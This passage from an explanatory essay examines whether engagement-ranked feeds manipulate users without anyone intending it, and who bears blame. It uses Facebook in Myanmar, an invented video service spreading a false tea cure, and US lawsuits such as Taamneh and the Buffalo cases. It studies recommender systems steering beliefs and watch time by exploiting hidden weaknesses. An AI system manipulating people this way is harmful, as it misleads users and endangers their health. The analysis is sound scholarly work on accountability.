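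Most of the other documents that Amnesty quotes on ranking date from 2019 or 2020 and describe Facebook in general. Amnesty infers that the same systems worked in much the same way in Myanmar in 2017. That inference is reasonable, but it does not show how large the effect was. The MSI weights cannot have contributed to the violence of 2017, because Facebook introduced them in January 2018.

Researchers also cannot observe what would have happened in Myanmar without the feed. The country gained mobile internet, Facebook and openly contested elections within a few years, so comparing the years before and after cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. Facebook may hold data that would help, as Facebook (2018) said it was preserving data for investigators, including content from the accounts and pages it had removed. If it also kept viewing records, researchers could count how many people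 saw the military's posts through recommendations and estimate how many would have seen them in a chronological feed. They still would not know whether a post led anyone to join or support the violence.

### When Facebook knew

The evidence on when Facebook was warned is much better. In November 2012, Htaike Htaike Aung, who worked for a Myanmar technology organisation, told Facebook's director of global public policy about hate speech on the platform at a conference in Baku. A year later, the journalist Aela Callan raised the problem at Facebook's headquarters. In March 2014, Schissler described the dehumanising posts to six employees on a call. The authorities temporarily blocked Facebook after the Mandalay riots that July, so the company almost certainly knew of the danger for the three years before the killings.

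These warnings were mainly about hateful posts, and warnings about how Facebook distributed them came later. David Madden, who founded a technology organisation in Myanmar, told Amnesty International that he and his colleagues had pointed out how fast dangerous posts went viral, though they did not talk about algorithms in those terms. In 2016, Facebook's own researchers studied German political groups and found that its recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. By then the company had evidence that its recommendations could feed extremism and had received repeated warnings about hatred in Myanmar, but someone still had to recognise that the evidence might apply there.

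The warnings about the 2018 change concerned ranking from the start. Peretti described the problem within a year of the launch, and Facebook's researchers had reports from political parties by April 2019. By April 2020, Zuckerberg had discussed remedies with Stepanov's team, and an effect that nobody had sought in January 2018 had become a known drawback of keeping the weights. How much blame the company deserves can depend on whether April 2019 or April 2020 is treated as the date by which it knew.

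Warnings can be mistaken, and large companies receive many from people with something to gain. But Facebook had the data, so it was far better placed than Peretti or Schissler to check. In 2018, almost six years after the meeting in Baku, it still could not provide the UN mission with figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar.

Once criticism became intense, Facebook responded mostly with content moderation. In August 2018, it admitted having been "too slow", as Fortune (2018) reported, and banned Myanmar's commander-in-chief along with pages and accounts that almost 12 million people followed, according to CyberScoop. It also hired more Burmese speakers. By spring 2020, it was also changing the ranking in Myanmar as part of its work on downstream MSI. Moderation remains patchy. Human Rights Myanmar, which monitored hate speech for a 2026 report, found that Facebook deleted half of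 the hateful posts during the monitoring period but left most of the others up, even after the group reported them and appealed.

In December 2021, Rohingya claimants filed parallel civil cases against Meta, formerly Facebook, in the United States and the United Kingdom. Refugee groups also asked Meta to pay for a $1 million education project in the camps in Bangladesh, but it refused. Both cases were still active in September 2022, when Amnesty published its report. Amnesty had asked what Meta did before 2017 to stop its algorithms from amplifying hatred of the Rohingya. Meta said it could not provide information about that period because of the litigation.

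## Arguments about moral responsibility when nobody intended the effect

Internal documents show roughly when Facebook's staff learned that the 2018 ranking rewarded outrage. How much that date matters depends on whether a feed can manipulate its users without anyone intending it to, and on who is responsible for a harm that nobody intended. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about both questions.

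An invented case makes the answers easier to compare. A video service ranks videos by predicted watch time. In January, several creators post videos claiming that a herbal tea cures high blood pressure and that people who drink it can stop taking their tablets. Viewers tend to watch to the end, so the system recommends the videos widely, and some viewers come to believe the claims. Nobody at the company notices until June, when an analyst compares randomly assigned feeds and finds that the ranking is spreading the belief. The managers read her report but don't change the ranking until September.

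### Manipulation without a manipulator

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating someone as "intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making" by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly leaves a person only one reasonable option. Lying is one way to manipulate people. Putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria may be another, because it works through a bias customers don't notice, although the benefit might justify it.

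By this definition, the video service does not manipulate anyone into believing in the tea before June, because nobody there is trying to influence what viewers think about it. The report does not obviously change this, since the managers still want only watch time. But they have intended all along to influence whether viewers keep watching. If the ranking does that by exploiting a weakness viewers cannot see, the company has been manipulating them into watching since January, and the false belief is a side effect.

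The philosopher Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* argues that manipulation does not have to be hidden. In one example, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She sees exactly what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In another, Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter are trying to provoke her and believes that the algorithm favours such posts, but she still comes away angrier at the left. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, an act would stop being manipulation once the victim saw through it, even though the manipulator had done nothing different. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use open guilt trips are usually trying and failing to hide their strategy, but that does not explain why the father's guilt trip works even though his daughter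 sees through it.

Marcia Baron weakens the requirement that manipulation be intentional. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, she says manipulation needs only "a combination of intent and recklessness", meaning that the manipulator aims to get someone to do something and is reckless about how. She thinks manipulators may even be unaware of their aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, whose extravagant presents make her neglectful relatives feel guilty, though she never consciously intends this.

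Baron's account fits the video service fairly well. The company wants people to keep watching, and after June its managers know that a false cure is one reason they do. Whether the managers were reckless before June depends on whether they had thought about the risk. If it never occurred to them that people might watch dangerous nonsense to the end, they were at most negligent.

Klenk requires less than recklessness. In his original account, someone manipulates a person if two things are true:

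- they aim to get the person to do, think or feel something by some method, and
- they disregard whether that method shows the person any reasons for doing so.

A politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes therefore manipulates voters. The watch-time ranking is similar, because it would recommend a cardiologist's lecture instead if people watched that for longer.

This version still requires somebody with an aim. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces the aim with a function. A recommender's function is to keep people engaged, which explains its selections, whatever its designers intended. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), an earlier post in the same series, calls YouTube's influence on viewers "non-accidental" for this reason. On this view, the video service manipulates its viewers both before and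 after June.

Klenk's definition is very broad. He acknowledges the risk of classifying too many AI systems as manipulative, and the problem extends beyond AI. A radio station that picks songs people won't switch off is also indifferent to their reasons. Klenk can accept such cases because he does not treat manipulation as always wrong, and he suspects that parents are often justified in influencing small children this way. But this means that calling the video service manipulative does not settle whether it did anything wrong. The tea videos are worse than catchy songs because they endanger people's health, and his definition does not include that danger.

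The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another option, which is to call an algorithm manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways. This seems more useful for assigning blame because it identifies something a person could have done differently. The judgement about the months before June would then depend on what the company had checked before launch.

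Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm of manipulation is to people's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that a target of manipulation can still be fully autonomous, so researchers need evidence that manipulative technology reduces autonomy. A viewer who checks the tea claim with a doctor, for example, may have lost very little autonomy.

### Testing a feed on four axes

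Carroll and colleagues describe four axes that definitions of manipulation by AI systems can use, but they do not settle on one definition. Whether the tea videos count as manipulation depends on which axes a definition uses.

| Axis | Question | The tea videos |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Would influencing people raise the system's score in training? | Yes for getting people to watch. For the false belief, only if believers then watch more |
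| Intent | Does the system plan towards the influence? | Unlikely, if it predicts one viewing at a time |
| Covertness | How far are people unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | Viewers know the service recommends videos, but not why it chose these |
| Harm | Would people have been better off without the influence? | Yes, if they stopped taking their tablets |

A system could manipulate people without any incentive to do so, because an untrained system might do it by chance. A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent would be too broad. It would cover a system that recommends a harmful video once while trying options at random, even if it never does so again.

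Covertness is hard to measure. Researchers can ask people whether a feed has changed them, but asking makes them more likely to say yes. Carroll and colleagues also argue that influence people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. Marianne's case is hard to classify this way. She knows how the posts affect her and doesn't welcome it, but nobody is forcing her to read them.

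Calling an effect harmful requires a value judgement. Most people would agree that abandoning blood pressure tablets for tea is harmful, but they would disagree about a political shift to the left or right. Some researchers avoid the judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. That definition would include software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more, even though such software would be useless if it had no influence.

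The table stays the same in June because its axes describe the software and its effects, not what the managers know. The axes can help establish that something has gone wrong, but not who should be held responsible.

### Whether a recommender can intend a belief

If software could have intentions, they might be evidence about its owner. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws a definition from criminal law, partly so that developers can check that their systems do not intend harm. A system directly intends a result if it meets four conditions, which can be applied to the tea videos in turn:

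1. **Free agency:** the system could have acted differently. The recommender meets this condition because it had other videos to show.
2. **Knowledge:** it can observe or infer the result. The recommender observes how long people watch. It cannot observe what they believe about tea, though it might infer something if believers behave differently.
3. **Foreseeable causality:** by its own estimate, its action could cause the result. The recommender estimates watch time and makes no estimate of belief.
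4. **Aim:** it wants the result, or it had alternatives that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. The recommender's objective is watch time, and it has no expectations about belief to compare.

The recommender therefore intends people to watch the tea videos but does not intend them to believe the claim. A result can be intended even if it is unlikely. Ashton gives the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss, but who still intends to hit his target.

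Suppose that after June the engineers add a model that predicts which videos will leave people with false beliefs, but the managers give its predictions no weight in the ranking. The system now has an estimate of the harm, and it had alternatives that it expected to cause less. Under the second half of the last condition in Ashton's definition, it arguably begins to intend the false beliefs once the company starts to measure them. That would be awkward, because a company could keep its software from meeting the definition by never measuring beliefs. Ashton's partial answer is that courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it.

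Ashton expects algorithms to do harm mostly through side effects. English law deals with side effects through the concept of *oblique intent*, which is roughly what the Model Penal Code calls knowledge. It applies, for example, to someone who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money and does not want the passengers to die, but knows that they almost certainly will.

Whether the managers obliquely intend the result after June depends on whether it is described for one viewer or for the whole audience. Suppose each viewer has a one in a thousand chance of believing the claim. Any particular viewer is then very unlikely to believe it, but it is practically certain that some of a million viewers will. The managers chose one ranking for the whole audience, so the description covering the whole audience seems right, and they would therefore obliquely intend that some viewers be misled. *The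 Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intent to include only results the agent desires, not side effects, so under its definition the managers would not intend this.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) offers a simpler test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. A system that predicts one viewing at a time would have recommended the tea videos even if they could not change anyone's beliefs, because people watch them anyway. A system that plans further ahead might have learned that believers come back for more videos about tea. If it would have recommended something else without that effect, then by this test it intended the belief. As with Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering, this comparison requires a simulation.

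### Failing people by design

A company might wrong its users even if it never changes what they believe. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that feeds frustrate people's considered desires "by design". Like the platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, feeds rely on behaviour, which is poor evidence of what people want on reflection.

Someone may watch a video for twelve seconds because they enjoy such videos, or because it caught their eye even though they think it a waste of time. They may also have hated it, or looked away to talk to their spouse. The system records the same twelve seconds in each case. Brown also cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own phone use and kept them to the final weeks, without any reward. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day.

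"By design" here means that the failure follows from the choice of data, much as bathroom scales cannot distinguish fat from muscle. It does not mean "on purpose", since no company sets out to frustrate its users' considered desires. But because the failure follows from the choice of data, it is harder for a company to excuse it as a malfunction. A viewer who wanted reliable health information and kept getting videos about tea would have had grounds for complaint since January, even if they believed nothing in the videos.

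However, the argument shows only that behaviour is incomplete evidence of what people want on reflection, not that feeds usually get it wrong. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, though not the political ones. Brown accepts that no real platform ranks by engagement alone, and thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after noticing what Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting to her.

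Part of the remedy is to ask people what they want. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and take the answer into account. But platforms have a reason not to ask, because they profit from time that some users wish they had spent elsewhere.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. People normally answer for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. If the machine keeps learning after its release, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them. It makes no sense to blame the machine either, so there is nobody to hold responsible.

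Ashton describes a similar gap in criminal law. A system may learn to do something that would be a crime if a person did it, even though its owner never told it to. The owner cannot be an accomplice, because that requires someone else to commit a crime, and software cannot commit one.

The tea videos seem to fall into this gap before June, because no engineer chose them or could have predicted the particular claim they made. But a feed has an identifiable operator. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on AI agents that act on their own, sometimes with no identifiable human responsible for them. She contrasts them with companies, Hindu idols and rivers, which have legal personality but act through people whom the law can question and replace. The video service is a company, and its managers can change the ranking at any time,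 but it is still difficult to decide whether they are at fault.

One reply to Matthias is that choosing an objective is an act. Somebody decided to rank videos by watch time, knowing that watch time does not measure truth. That person did not need to predict the tea videos to be responsible for them, just as someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground does not need to predict which child it will bite. Leaving the objective in place is a further decision. In a case about trading software that Ashton discusses, a Singapore court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. That makes sense for a program that never changes, but the video service could revise its ranking at any time, and from June its managers had the report when deciding whether to do so.

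This reply assumes that people can be to blame for harm they did not intend but could have foreseen. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that negligence law misallocates responsibility if it lets developers call a harm unforeseeable merely because its causal path was novel or obscure. The disagreement is about how specific a prediction has to be. In January, nobody could have foreseen a false claim about tea and blood pressure, but anyone could have foreseen that some of the videos people watch to the end would contain false medical advice. If a prediction as general as "something may go wrong" were enough, every inventor would be to blame for any harm their invention caused. The prediction about medical advice seems specific enough because it suggests a precaution, which is to check popular health videos before recommending them widely.

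### How much blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a formula for the degree of blame that does not require intent:

blame = (*p* − *p*′) × (*N* − extra cost) / *N*

Here *p* is the probability of the bad outcome given what the agent did, and *p*′ is its probability under an alternative. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent. The larger *N* is, the less cost excuses the agent. The formula reflects that people do not usually blame Bob for refusing to give up his life to save Tom, although Tom would have lived. If there are several alternatives, the highest figure counts.

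Suppose the bad outcome is that 100,000 viewers come to believe the tea claim, and the alternative is a ranking that checks health videos. Checking costs 20 units, and *N* is 100. All the figures are invented.

| | Probability with watch-time ranking | Probability with checks | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 |
| After June | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56 |

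The report increases the managers' blame 35-fold, although the ranking is the same, because the probabilities are the managers' own estimates at the time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that these estimates are reasonable, so the managers cannot escape blame by refusing to think about the risk. If a sensible manager would have put the January figures at 0.30 and 0.10, the blame before June would be 0.16, ten times as high. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also concede that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective. A company that exaggerates the cost of the checks will look less blameworthy than it is.

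### Many hands

The formula treats the company as one agent, but a product manager chose watch time, engineers trained the model and executives approved the plan. When so many people contribute to what an organisation does, it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the *problem of many hands* in 1980.

Applying the formula to one employee at a time makes the problem worse. If an engineer had refused to work on the ranking, a colleague would have done the work instead, and the outcome would have been just as likely. The difference in probability is zero, so the engineer's blame under the formula is also zero. The same is true of every replaceable employee, even though the company as a whole scores 0.56.

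Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of causation avoids this result. In their example, Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she doesn't. She still caused the breakage, because the account allows a comparison with the case where neither of them throws and the bottle stays intact. By the same reasoning, the engineer helped to cause the harm even though a replacement was available. How much to blame someone for a contribution that made no difference is still disputed, but people who reject the excuse "someone else would have done it" from others have little basis for using it themselves.

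Written records also reduce the problem. The analyst's report shows who knew about the harm and who could stop it, much as Anna Stepanov's memo of April 2020 does for one of Facebook's decisions. After June, the managers know about the harm and can stop it. An engineer who has read the report can object but cannot order a change, and so deserves less blame.

Video creators contribute too. A creator who invented the cure to attract views intends people to believe it, because their belief is the means to the views. Ashton explains that the law treats necessary means as directly intended, even for a man who bribed a mayor only to expose corruption. A creator who sincerely believes in the tea is mistaken and perhaps careless. The company might argue that the creators' free choice to lie breaks the link between its ranking and the harm, as another person's voluntary act sometimes does in law.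 This is a weak moral defence, because the company's system selected those videos from everything people had uploaded. The creators' guilt also does not reduce the company's, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

Each viewer who watches a video to the end makes the system slightly more likely to recommend it to others, usually without knowing. A person who doubts a video's claim and shares it anyway is more at fault. Klenk warns against theories that blame victims for failing to notice manipulation, partly because governments may then find it easier to educate the public than to restrain the companies.

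Advertisers pay for the attention the ranking captures. Most cannot see which videos their money supports, so they deserve little blame for paying before June. An advertiser who reads the analyst's findings and keeps paying is in a similar position to the managers but has less power over the ranking.

Some responsibilities do not depend on blame. Suppose the company had taken every reasonable precaution and the tea videos had still got through. It would still be the only organisation that knows who watched them, and it would still have earned money from the views. Both facts are reasons for it to contact those viewers and correct the claim at its own expense. The company would therefore have a duty to help the viewers even if a responsibility gap meant that nobody was to blame. It can act only once it knows about the harm, but if it then waits until September, the delay is itself a fault.

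### Risky agents without intentions

Many laws make liability depend on intent, so a company might escape liability by giving a person's job to a program that has no intentions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose treating AI programs as agents acting on behalf of people. They would hold those people to objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would do, instead of looking for a state of mind in the software.

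They recommend that the law presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also recommend that, where a human would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use a program be liable if they fail to take reasonable care. Stricter existing standards, such as those for people who manage others' money, would still apply.

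Ayres and Balkin argue that the usual reason for requiring a guilty mind does not apply to software. The requirement protects human freedom, because people who fear punishment for innocent mistakes may keep quiet or avoid worthwhile activities. A program has no freedom to protect, and fear of punishment does not deter it from speaking.

People could be liable for a program's effects in three ways. A company could answer for what a program does on its behalf, as employers do for employees. It could be liable for designing, training or supervising the program badly, in which case courts would weigh the risks of the design against its usefulness. Or it could be liable for offering the public a program that foreseeably endangers users or others.

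Ayres and Balkin discuss chatbots that falsely accuse people of crimes and models that copy protected works, but their proposal is easy to apply to the video service. A court would ask whether a reasonable company would have ranked health videos by watch time without safeguards, so nobody would have to prove what the managers intended. For defamation, the safeguards Ayres and Balkin list are testing, filters, warnings and regular updates as new problems appear. If a reasonable company would have tested its ranking on health videos, this one was at fault before June. It was almost certainly at fault after June, because a reasonable company would not have left such a report unanswered until September.

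Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that AI systems cannot have intentions because they lack minds. They say legal intent has never depended simply on someone's inner state, since courts infer it from conduct and convict companies, which have no minds either. But both sides would have the law ascribe intentions to programs, and both attribute a program's conduct to the people behind it. For the video service, the disagreement would matter mainly if a penalty depended on calling the harm intentional.

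A more serious objection, particularly for feeds, is that the fear of being sued can influence a program's owner even though it cannot influence the program. If a video service were liable for foreseeable false beliefs, it might stop recommending health videos altogether, including accurate ones. Responding to a related worry, Ayres and Balkin argue that the law does not protect someone who knowingly defames a public figure just because listeners want to hear it. That answer works better for text that a program writes than for a feed, which distributes what people say. A cardiologist whose lecture is no longer recommended is a human speaker with the freedom that the guilty-mind requirement was meant to protect. Courts could reduce the problem by requiring only reasonable precautions, but a company that cannot predict what a court will find reasonable may still remove too much.

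Kaminski warns in *The Developing Law of AI* that risk regulation "comes with baggage". One difficulty with feeds is that a court can weigh a risk only if people agree that the outcome is bad. Doctors can count the strokes among people who stopped taking their tablets, but there is no comparable way to count the harm when a feed makes people slightly more conservative, as X's did in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

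Under an objective standard, a company that honestly missed the risk could owe the same compensation as one that ignored its own analyst's report, because both fell short of reasonable care and their viewers suffered the same harm. That is fair to the viewers, but most people would condemn the second company more. To do so, they need to know who read the report and when.

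## Lawsuits over recommendation systems in the United States

A plaintiff in an American court seldom has to prove that a company meant to do harm. The required proof varies by legal theory, and several theories still depend on what the company knew.

| Legal theory | What the plaintiff must prove about the company's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Aiding and abetting | It knowingly and culpably helped someone else do wrong |
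| Deceptive practices, under New Mexico's statute | It knowingly misled people |
| Public nuisance, under New Mexico's statute | It knowingly created or kept up something harmful to the public |
| Failure to warn | It knew of a danger, or should have known |
| Negligence | Nothing, if a reasonable company would have foreseen the risk and taken more care |
| Defective product | Nothing, if the design was unreasonably dangerous |

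A plaintiff who wants compensation must also prove that the company caused the harm. In lawsuits about what somebody came to believe, proving this has become a bigger obstacle than the company's lack of intent.

### Knowing help

On 1 January 2017, a gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. The family of Nawras Alassaf, one of the dead, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a US statute that makes people liable for an act of terrorism if they knowingly give substantial help to those who commit it. The family argued that the companies had known for years that ISIS recruited on their platforms, and that their recommender systems helped ISIS by showing its posts to the people most likely to be interested.

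The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment. Their algorithms matched its posts with likely viewers as they did all other content, and Thomas called them "agnostic" about content. Once the systems were running, the companies had at most stood back and watched. The family did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms.

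This reasoning protects companies that are indifferent to the content they recommend. Thomas left room for a different result if a platform consciously chose to promote one terrorist group's posts. An owner who tuned a feed to favour such a group might therefore be liable, while a company that tuned it for clicks would not be, even if the same posts reached the same people. The managers of the video service in the tea example would probably also escape an aiding claim. Although they knew about the false cure by June, they ranked those videos by the same formula as all the others.

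### Claims that need no intent

Negligence fits a case like this better. The plaintiff has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and harmed them as a result. Product liability focuses on the product itself, so a plaintiff can win if the design was unreasonably dangerous, in many states even if the manufacturer was careful.

Blaming the design can also help plaintiffs avoid Section 230, the 1996 statute that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If someone posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote it but not Facebook. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued Snap over a car crash that killed their sons at more than 100 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of the young men had opened a Snapchat filter that displays the user's speed.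 The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, let the case proceed because the parents blamed Snap's own filter rather than anything a user had posted.

A ranking system is harder to classify than a speedometer, because it does nothing except arrange other people's posts.

### Whose conduct a recommendation is

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a recommendation is the company's own conduct or just part of publishing what users have posted. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" from videos that TikTok had recommended. The Third Circuit held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. It relied partly on the fact that the girl had not searched for the videos, and suggested that search results might be treated differently. The court allowed the mother to continue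 her case but did not decide whether TikTok was liable.

The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). Dylann Roof, a white supremacist, murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015, and the daughter of one victim claimed that Facebook's ranking had radicalised him. The court held that deciding which posts to display, and how, is what publishers do, even if they use an algorithm. Newspaper editors make similar decisions when they choose what goes on the front page.

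Both positions have uncomfortable results. If recommending a post makes it the company's own speech, Section 230 protects very little of a modern feed. If all ranking counts as publishing, a company could keep its protection even after learning that its system directs posts to the users they are most likely to harm. The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a brief to New York's highest court, proposes a middle position, in which the statute generally covers recommendations but not harmful design decisions. The two are hard to separate when a feed is ranked by engagement. Counting a comment as 30 likes, for example, is a design decision, but its only effect is to change which posts people see.

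The Supreme Court declined to rule on the question in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a companion case to *Taamneh*, and lower courts still disagree. In the federal lawsuits accusing social media companies of addicting young people, a judge held in 2024 that Section 230 protects the design of most of the features at issue, according to the order on FindLaw. She let the plaintiffs pursue claims that the companies had failed to warn users about known risks of addiction. By contrast, Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reports that Massachusetts' highest court allowed the state to sue over Instagram's addictive features themselves.

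In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit refused to hear Meta's early appeal in the federal cases because Section 230 gives a company a defence against liability, not immunity from being sued, as Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) explains. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) notes that the judges avoided deciding whether the defence was valid. Meta and the other companies must wait until the end of a case to appeal on this point, which exposes them to trials in which jurors can read what their staff wrote.

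### The Buffalo lawsuits

In May 2022, Payton Gendron, a white 18-year-old, murdered ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He had adopted the "Great Replacement" conspiracy theory, which holds that elites are deliberately replacing white populations. He later told a court that he "believed what I read online and acted out of hate" (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*).

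Survivors and victims' relatives brought four lawsuits against companies including Meta, Alphabet (which owns Google and YouTube), Reddit, Amazon, Discord and 4chan. Their argument had five steps:

1. The companies designed their platforms to encourage compulsive use.
2. The gunman became addicted to them.
3. The platforms showed him racist and violent material.
4. He came to believe it.
5. He planned and committed the murders.

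A trial judge refused to dismiss the lawsuits in March 2024. In July 2025, New York's Appellate Division, Fourth Department, reversed that decision in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The vote was 3–2, according to the law professor Eric Goldman's *Social Media Services Aren’t Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*.

The majority focused on the third step. Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect* (2025) summarises the majority's view that recommendation algorithms are both a publishing activity under Section 230 and editorial decisions under the First Amendment. This left the families in what a commentary on Casemine calls a "Heads I win, Tails you lose" position, because the First Amendment would protect a recommendation if they called it the company's own speech, as the Third Circuit had.

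The families appealed to the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. Its *Case Issue Statements* (New York Court of Appeals, 2026) listed, among the questions for argument in September, whether social media platforms are products. On 23 November 2026, the court upheld the dismissals without answering that question.

The four judges in the majority relied on proximate cause in the claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit. Proximate cause requires that harm follow from conduct closely and foreseeably enough to justify liability. Even accepting the families' allegations as true for the purpose of argument, the judges held that the murders were not a natural and foreseeable consequence of how the companies had designed and run their platforms, and that the gunman's acts were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". The majority therefore did not need to decide whether Section 230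 protected these three companies. It applied the statute to Amazon, Twitch, Discord and 4chan because the families had never specified which of those companies' features were addictive.

In *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, Goldman (2026) notes that the majority opinion is unsigned and only six paragraphs long. In a footnote, the majority limited its ruling to the "unusual facts" of a case in which the addictive features had allegedly harmed the gunman rather than the plaintiffs. A teenager who sues a platform over their own addiction can therefore still argue every point in New York. Goldman suspects that the majority added the footnote to win Judge Caitlin Halligan's vote.

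Halligan wrote separately to explain why she joined the majority. She noted that the gunman had planned an extraordinarily violent crime in detail, and said she knew of no court that had held provocative content to be the proximate cause of a violent crime. She also worried about how far liability would extend if a correlation between social media use and one user's harmful act were enough. Finally, the families blamed the platforms partly for their racist content, and acknowledged that this content was a necessary link in the causal chain.

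Judge Jenny Rivera and two colleagues dissented and would have let the families continue suing Meta, Alphabet and Reddit. Rivera quoted the gunman's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict" whose "mental health has seriously degraded". The diary supports the claim of addiction, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have foreseen the murders.

Halligan agreed with the dissenters that the families had properly alleged "tortiously designed addictive products", so four of the seven judges accepted the families' account of the design, although the families lost. Halligan also doubted that the court's earlier test for Section 230, which protects "traditional editorial functions", could settle whether a modern platform's conduct counts as one.

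The result depends largely on how specifically one describes what the companies should have foreseen. Nobody at Meta could have predicted this attack on this supermarket, but somebody at these companies could have predicted that another user might absorb racist propaganda and kill people, because racist gunmen had already attacked the church in Charleston and two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The majority evidently required something more specific. That is reasonable, because billions of people use these platforms and almost any crime is predictable for somebody among them. The dissenters could reply that the rarity of a harm does not excuse a company that could have prevented it cheaply, and that only a trial would show whether it could.

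The families also faced a dilemma that would arise in most lawsuits over beliefs. They had to emphasise addictive design to avoid Section 230. But addiction alone does not explain the murders, because someone equally addicted to chess videos would have had no reason to attack the supermarket. To connect the design with the deaths, the families had to rely on the racist content, which exposed them to the Section 230 defence again.

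No court examined whether ranked feeds had radicalised the gunman. New York's attorney general investigated in 2022 and mainly blamed 4chan, an anonymous message board that does not build a personalised feed for each user. If she was right, the companies might still have won at trial, because he could have formed the same beliefs without engagement ranking. Records of what each platform recommended to him would help to show whether ranking influenced him, but the families lost before a jury could consider any.

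### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the kind of case that the New York judges had left open. A young woman said she had become addicted to social media as a child, and that this had led to depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance). TikTok and Snap settled before trial. Axios reports that the jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent, awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

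Jurors could find the companies negligent without deciding that anyone at either one wanted to make her ill. California has a stricter standard for punitive damages, which require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, though malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. To award them, the jurors must therefore have concluded that the companies did something worse than overlook a risk. Conscious disregard is close to recklessness on the Model Penal Code's scale.

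JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, describes the verdict as one for defective product design, while Axios describes it as one for negligence. Neither theory requires intent. On 9 June, the trial judge refused the companies' request for a new trial, rejecting their Section 230 defence because the verdict was based on design features, not content. The companies appealed in July.

This plaintiff could prove causation more easily than the Buffalo families could have. She used the platforms and suffered the harm herself, so no other person's crime came between the design and the injury. California law required her to show that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm, not that it was the only cause. Her doctors could describe her condition, and jurors could compare it with how much time she spent online. She also did not have to prove that the platforms had changed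 any of her opinions.

This was a bellwether trial, a test case that helps both sides judge what similar claims are worth. Six million dollars is trivial to Meta and Google, but thousands of people have sued, and a thousand similar awards would total $6 billion.

### The $567 million order

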